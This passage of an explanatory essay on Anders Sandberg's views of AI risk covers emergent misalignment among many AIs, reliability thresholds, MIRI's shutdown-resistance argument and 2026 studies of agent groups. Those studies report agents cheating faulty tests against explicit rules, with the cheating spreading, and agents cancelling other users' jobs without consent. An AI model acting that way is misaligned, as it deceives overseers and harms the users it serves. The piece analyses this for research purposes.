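Meanwhile everyone gets many AI assistants, which deal with one another. One person's calendar AI talks to another's, and they work out that their owners should record a podcast together. They suggest it and book a time once both people respond positively. Where interests conflict, other AIs arbitrate. Everyone is well served, but more and more of the initiative comes from the software.

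Together these dealings form a system that optimises for something, much as a market does, but nobody has chosen what. Sandberg compared it to a matrix of interactions filled in at random: "That one is not aligned, even though all the parts are aligned." At first people notice only that the world is getting stranger, and the AIs have a good explanation each time. Then the price of nickel rises so far that AI companies colonise the asteroid belt to get more of it, and nobody can really say why. In the end the system optimises the world for things that no human selected and that have no value to any human or AI. The system need not be intelligent or conscious. People who want to stop it have to coordinate against it from inside it.

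The advisers at the start of the story do little more than the 2012 oracle would have. The paper on oracles dealt with flawed motives behind the answers. In this story, the answers are good and the motives are sound, so checking each AI separately would not reveal the problem.

In *Living with robots*, a set of slides from his years at FHI, Sandberg gave two small precedents, both involving algorithms with "the wrong emergent properties". One was the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a plunge in American share prices that largely reversed within about half an hour. The other was "the world's most expensive book", a textbook about flies that two Amazon sellers were using programs to price in 2011. One program slightly undercut the competitor by charging 0.998 times its price, while the other charged 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each rule was reasonable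 by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent every round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

Both cases also show why the scenario may not happen. People noticed the absurd prices, and, as Sandberg himself mentioned, stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. The disaster he describes would require feedback that is harder to spot and that people depend on too much to switch off.

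The interviewer objected that someone from 1800 might say our world had gone badly wrong. Sandberg largely agreed. He wants a bigger brain and an end to ageing, and he knows this future frightens other people, but he sees this as a human disagreement. People before the Industrial Revolution would have found gay rights immoral, and later generations came to accept them through a long intellectual and cultural debate. A world shaped by interactions between programs would not have come about for human reasons.

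This distinction is less clear than he made it sound. Earlier in the same conversation he said that the Industrial Revolution had taken power from Europe's monarchs, although nobody obviously meant it to, and that the political parties of the 1970s would have rejected the internet had they foreseen it. Nobody deliberated over those changes beforehand either. It may matter more whether people can still understand a change afterwards and reverse it if they dislike it. Sandberg hopes for a "cyborg civilization", in which AI advises and coordinates while people keep supplying goals and values. He admits that this will be tremendously hard, since human politics already goes wrong without AI.

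### The reliability threshold

People will hand over this much only to systems they can rely on. Sandberg distinguishes reliability from predictability. A child cannot always predict what a good parent will do but can trust that it will be good. If a user could predict an AI's every answer, the AI would never give them a new idea.

Reliability also limits how long a task an AI can complete. If an AI has the same 10 per cent chance of failing every hour, the share of runs still on track after t hours is 0.9<sup>t</sup>, so half have failed by about seven hours. At 1 per cent an hour, it takes about 69 hours for half to fail.

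Sandberg thinks AI may improve suddenly once it passes a certain threshold. He compares this to a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a successor to the early computer ENIAC. People told him that valves broke so often that a bigger machine would never work. Von Neumann replaced each logic gate with three and took the majority result, so that one could break without affecting the outcome. Repeating this can make the error rate as low as desired, provided that the parts' initial reliability is above a certain threshold.

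Sandberg gave no formula in the interview, but the simplest case needs only one. Three copies of a system answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability p, their errors are independent, and the vote is counted perfectly. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p<sup>3</sup>. The total is:

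3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup>

The same formula applies again if three such groups vote.

| Error rate of one copy | Majority of three copies | Majority of three such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% |

Extra copies help if each copy's error rate is below 50 per cent, and they help far more when it is well below that. If the rate is above 50 per cent, they make things worse. In practice the threshold is lower, because the vote counter can also fail. If the counter reverses the result 5 per cent of the time, three copies with a 10 per cent error rate give a combined error of 7.5 per cent, and no number of extra copies can bring it below 5 per cent. For an open-ended task such as writing a business plan, there may be no simple vote to count. Sandberg suggested that another AI might guess which attempt is best,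 but said the result would still not be very reliable.

The assumption of independence is even more important. Valves mostly burn out separately, but copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to misunderstand the same things. Suppose that each copy is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but that in half of those cases all the copies make the same mistake. A vote among three copies then lowers the error rate only to about 5.8 per cent, and even a thousand copies could not bring it below 5 per cent. If the copies share all their errors, voting does not reduce them. A wrong answer also looks more trustworthy when all the copies agree on it.

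Sandberg did not raise this problem when he described the threshold, but one of his examples suggests a partial remedy. He called the internet the best example of a reliable system because it consists of many different systems, none of which can rely on the others to work properly or even be honest. A vote among different models should therefore be more reliable than a vote among copies, as long as the models do not share the same blind spots.

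Sandberg agreed with the interviewer that more reliable agents might also be more dangerous. An AI that stays unreliable will remain a "sideshow", so he could see a case for not wanting reliability to rise too fast. But an AI also has to be reliably safe, and reliable AI monitors could raise the alarm when other systems misbehave. None of this would prevent the disaster that individually aligned agents could cause together. Redundancy helps each agent do its own job but doesn't change their combined effect. It could even bring that disaster closer by encouraging people to delegate more.

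### From forecast to evidence in 2026

In July 2025 Sandberg said that nobody knew where the threshold was, but that AI might cross it in the next few years. He expected this to matter most in programming. Below the threshold, AI given a long programming task would write bad and incomprehensible code. Above it, AI would reliably split a large job into pieces and carry them out, and companies could use software to improve their software.

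Sixteen months later much of this had happened. In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences on 16 November 2026, Sandberg wrote that AI could now implement entire coding projects, including testing. He cited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as reporting that AI led 1 per cent of its research projects in January 2026 and 26 per cent in August. He also cited an assessment by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. He warned that producing more code is not the same as being more productive, because it is easy to write too much.

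These figures support his forecast about programming, but they measure the pace of research and AI's share in it, not how often AI makes mistakes. An AI can do a day's work often enough to be very valuable and still be far less reliable than a computer chip. For example, if an AI finishes an eight-hour task half the time and its failure rate is constant, it has about an 8 per cent chance of failing in each hour. The longest task it could finish 99 times out of 100 would take only about seven minutes.

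The essay's main subject is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Sandberg traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and says that futurists in the 1990s and researchers at FHI came to see it as extremely dangerous. They relied on the general form of the paperclip argument: an AI can have any goal, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no one to stop the AI, and most goals are very harmful to humanity if pursued far enough. Self-improvement shortens the time in which people can still outwit the machines, which creates the risk of a "winner takes all" outcome. Sandberg called this one of the more likely forms of serious global AI risk, especially because those who believe they must win the race have a strong motive to neglect safety.

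This emphasis differs from 2025, when he put most of the risk in a world of many AIs, and from 1998, when he argued that rivals and early prototypes would probably keep any one group from pulling far ahead. These views don't flatly contradict each other, since he says that other serious scenarios exist, and a race among many competitors can still end with one winner. But he now takes the possibility of one group pulling far ahead more seriously than he did in 1998, and its decisive advantage could come from AI that speeds up AI research.

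He also argues that AI is dangerous even if superintelligence is not close, because it already strengthens people with harmful aims. His examples are the jihadist group Boko Haram, hackers and authoritarian states. He adds that viruses designed by AI have worked in the laboratory. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, but they show that the method works.

Two months before the essay, the host of IT-säkerhetspodden's *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026) introduced him as someone who was not troubled by AI and saw its problems as solvable. Sandberg himself complained about the images people use. Drawing on the Dutch futurist Fred Polak, he said that societies reason about the future through a stock of familiar pictures, and that the picture for AI is the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*, which doesn't explain the risk very well. His own favourite example of an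 AI disaster has no robot or villain, so it is hard to depict.

He has also rarely given numerical estimates. He called the "winner takes all" outcome one of the more likely but did not give it a probability, and in the 2025 interview he gave neither a probability of catastrophe nor a date for superintelligence. The year 2030 comes up throughout that conversation, but it was the interviewer's assumption. The 5 per cent probability of extinction through AI in the 2008 survey was not his own estimate either.

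## Where he parts from pessimists, enthusiasts and critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once argued with Sandberg on the Extropians list about the limits of superintelligence, is less reluctant to give numbers. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim applies to a superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, as a reviewer on the forum LessWrong explains in *Book Review*. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably". MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

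Sandberg is more moderate than this only in being less certain. He takes extinction seriously but treats it as one of several possible outcomes.

### One machine or many

MIRI's argument starts from the claim that solving long, difficult problems is nearly the same thing as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish has no desires, yet it keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does. Engineers "grow" modern AI by training it and cannot choose or inspect the goals that result. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to like sugar. People who might switch an AI off or change it are obstacles to whatever goal it has. Many of these problems would appear only once the system was powerful, when engineers could not try again after a failure.

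Sandberg accepts much of this, including the point about obstacles. But he thinks the human values that language models absorb from text are a useful starting point, while MIRI considers them a superficial result of training. MIRI replies that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. Sandberg says nearly the same when he warns that a friendly model may act differently in the world, so the disagreement is about degree.

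He also doubts that a superintelligence has to be a single agent. In the Future of Life Institute interview he described Eric Drexler's alternative, in which one module proposes plans, another only judges them, and a third carries out the chosen plan. None of the three has goals of its own. Sandberg admitted that this design would still be risky. MIRI would answer that AI companies are trying to build goal-directed systems because those are the useful ones.

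The number of systems matters less to Yudkowsky than to Sandberg, because several superintelligences might keep a balance of power among themselves and exclude people from it. In Sandberg's favourite disaster scenario, many well-behaved AIs interact to produce an outcome nobody wanted. If he is right, developers could test every system separately, approve them all and still miss the danger.

### What groups of agents did in 2026

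Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested parts of that idea. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to one AI agent and to a team of nine copies, a project manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients already costs $1,445 per patient. The result therefore shows which goal the agent or team gave up.

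Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone. For the two least capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. But greater capability did not consistently widen the gap. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview teams lost 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17.

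Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though they explained the news results less well. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders fail to help because others are present. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, and having the manager write a safety specification, mostly fixed the problem, but peer review and a group chat did not reliably fix it. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

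Those agents shared an assignment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to Sandberg's world of personal assistants by comparing agents that each served one person with a single coordinator that served everybody, across 77 scenarios. The users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget, the last slots before a software release, or a fully booked clinic's calendar. The table gives results for two Claude models, with the separate agents free to message one another.

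| What the users shared | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient moved to make room also got a new one, in scenarios where the medical facts arrived over several calls.

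The agents failed in rather ordinary ways. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good result for the group could be bad for a particular user. In a fourth setting, group meals and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

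Again there were remedies. Firmer booking instructions raised Opus 5's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. A rule against checking out with unread messages fixed most of the failed group orders. But Sandberg's scenario involves a system that arises on its own, and as Paliskara and colleagues point out, such a system may have nobody to appoint a leader or write instructions.

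In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how bad behaviour spreads. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass. One OpenAI model broke this rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

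Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw the cheats went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. It reached only 12 per cent when planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test.

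Some results were more reassuring. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are a better measure of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

These agents do not quite fit Sandberg's phrase about aligned parts, because each time they cheated they broke an explicit rule. A pessimist could take them as evidence that a model's good behaviour is shallow, and the record of Opus 5.5 as evidence that training can make that behaviour more robust. The sepsis teams fit his idea better, since a bad result did not require anyone in them to want one.

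All three studies support his premise that approving each agent does not amount to approving the group, but they don't show a society drifting towards goals that nobody chose. The experimenters knew what a good outcome was, could measure the shortfall, and often found a simple fix. Nobody is in that position with an economy. None of the studies involved superintelligence, so they don't test MIRI's main prediction.

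### The enthusiasts and the locked doors

Sandberg also disagrees with people who are more hopeful than he is. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber would let AIs loose across the universe, have the best utility functions compete, and expect something glorious. (A utility function is a numerical measure of what a system is trying to achieve.) Sandberg said he wished he were that optimistic, but he doesn't believe competition naturally leads to the best future, and said "you actually need to work on it". The advisers in his disaster scenario also win by competing, and that competition rewards whatever helps a company survive.

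Max More, who gave the Extropians their principles, opposes alarm about AI. He is also known for the "proactionary principle", under which people should weigh what is lost by holding a technology back as well as the harm it might do. Sandberg feels that loss personally. He told the interviewer that every grey hair reminds him how badly we are handling ageing. But he still sees a case for not letting AI become reliable too quickly.

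The work he has in mind includes deciding which futures to rule out. Sandberg is wary of fixing values permanently, because any generation that had done so would have bound its descendants to its own mistakes. If the Romans had settled how we live, compassion would count for little. But he said that perhaps no future civilisation should be allowed to be cruel, and that the doors to existential threats should be closed and locked "very carefully". He would leave nearly everything else open, since we don't know the fundamentals of the universe and there may be no single right answer about how to live. He joked that a superintelligence might announce the meaning of life in a 100,000-page PDF with an executive summary, but he doubts this will happen and would rather hedge by keeping a diversity of ways of life.

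The proposal is attractive but hard to carry out. People disagree about whether it is cruel, for instance, to farm animals or to refuse someone a treatment against ageing. The proposal would also need an institution to enforce it, and one strong enough to prevent cruelty for ever could probably prevent many other things too. Sandberg himself thinks a permanent surveillance dystopia would be worth fighting "tooth and nail".

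### The charge of ideology

Other critics object to the whole tradition. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that research on existential risk carries on transhumanist ideology, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They group the movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The T and first E stand for transhumanism and Extropianism, and the last three letters stand for effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. The science writer Adam Becker makes a related case and doubts that much of the promised technology is possible.

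When FHI closed, Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* (2024) called the institute's interests "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies" and cited Bostrom's racist message to the Extropians list as evidence of what lay behind them. The magazine belongs to the Center for Genetics and Society, which has criticised Bostrom since at least 2006 for supporting genetic enhancement. The article also suggested, without offering evidence, that the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and supporter of effective altruism, might have influenced Oxford's decision to close the institute.

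Sandberg's career supports the history that critics tell. He sat on the Extropy Institute's board and then spent 17 years at FHI. The journalist Madhumita Murgia reported that he called himself an extropian while he was a senior research fellow at FHI, according to a podcast transcript excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He has never hidden the connection, and in 2015 he traced transhumanists' concern about existential risk to their other beliefs.

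His defence of Bostrom was weaker. According to Biopolitical Times, he said that "levels of offensiveness change as cultural attitudes change". That might excuse the email's wording, but the critics objected to the belief it expressed. The magazine quoted Linsey McGoey's reply in *Jacobin* that the main problem was the worldview behind the email.

Where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is true. Someone who has no interest in living for ever or settling space can still want to prevent a pandemic that would kill everybody, and several of Sandberg's reasons for caring about extinction concern people alive now. The criticism is stronger against claims about humanity's "potential", because people must first decide what would fulfil it.

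One passage in the Future of Life Institute interview shows why opponents of eugenics might worry. Sandberg imagined a society deciding that its technology had become too powerful for unstable people to wield, and arguing over how much "therapy and adjustment" its citizens should have. He presented this as a coming political struggle and did not recommend a policy. He also mentioned a survey in which only 9 per cent of people wanted a hypothetical pill to make them kinder, and thought the rest feared they would no longer be themselves.

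He replied to those who doubt the technology that alongside the hype bubble there is a "cope bubble" of people grasping at reasons why AI will change nothing important. He said that many proofs of what AI can never do are based on older systems and have not held up well. These replies address technical doubts but not the argument about values.

### Safety and the Leviathan

Soares argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, on which Sandberg has also appeared. In *On optimism and pessimism*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) distinguishes doubt that anyone can solve alignment from doubt that humanity can agree not to build a dangerous AI, which is a useful way to compare the two men. He finds Yudkowsky overconfident in the first doubt, but thinks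 excessive pessimism about agreement is more harmful because it can be self-fulfilling. People who expect everyone else to race have less reason to hold back.

Sandberg is more hopeful than Soares about aligning individual systems but less hopeful about coordination. The ban Soares favors would require the world's governments to cooperate. Sandberg said in the Future of Life Institute interview that even fairly safe AI might "shake the world apart at the seams" if it increased people's power to act without improving their ability to agree on what was safe and sane.

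A ban would also need enforcement, and Sandberg has doubted before that such controls would work. In 1996 he told Broderick that licensing nanotechnology would fail because a government would have no chokepoint to control. Frontier AI does have chokepoints. Sandberg noted in the interview that a new data centre takes a few years to build and that its servers may have to come by ship from Taiwan, though he was explaining why growth might be slow, not how to police it.

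He has written a book of about 600 pages on the wider problem, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, about what happens to human autonomy as AI and existential risk grow. The title recalls Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people need an overwhelmingly strong state, the Leviathan, to keep them from fighting. In a recorded talk on the book for the Foresight Institute, also titled *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg begins with a similar question: how can people have peace and prosperity when coordination is hard and everyone's mind is limited?

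Sandberg argues that institutions do some of our thinking for us. A queue lets people settle who goes first without arguing, and a baker can learn something about the wheat harvest from a market price. He treats such inventions as extensions of human cognition, and reasons that software can extend it just as queues and laws do. Until now, these inventions have depended on the choices of independent people. AI could take over more of the coordination, and the economy might then no longer need people to make their own decisions. Human autonomy would go from essential to "merely optional". He asks whether we can have the benefits of much better coordination and still keep "a liveable niche for humanity".

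AI could tell a government far more about what people want than votes do. Sandberg calculated that American voters send their government only about half a bit of information per second. This is roughly right, since 150 million people choosing between two candidates every four years produce a little over one bit per second. AI could also react in a crisis before officials could, much as earthquake warnings already slow trains in some countries. But it could also help an entrenched government watch its citizens and resist change.

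He faces the same trade-off over who should control AI models. If a few companies run all the powerful ones, stopping people from making biological weapons may be easier, but those companies also gain influence over the culture. Open models that anyone can run would be better for creativity and democracy. Society would then need another way to deal with people inventing "better doomsday weapons" at home, and Sandberg did not say in the interview what that would be.
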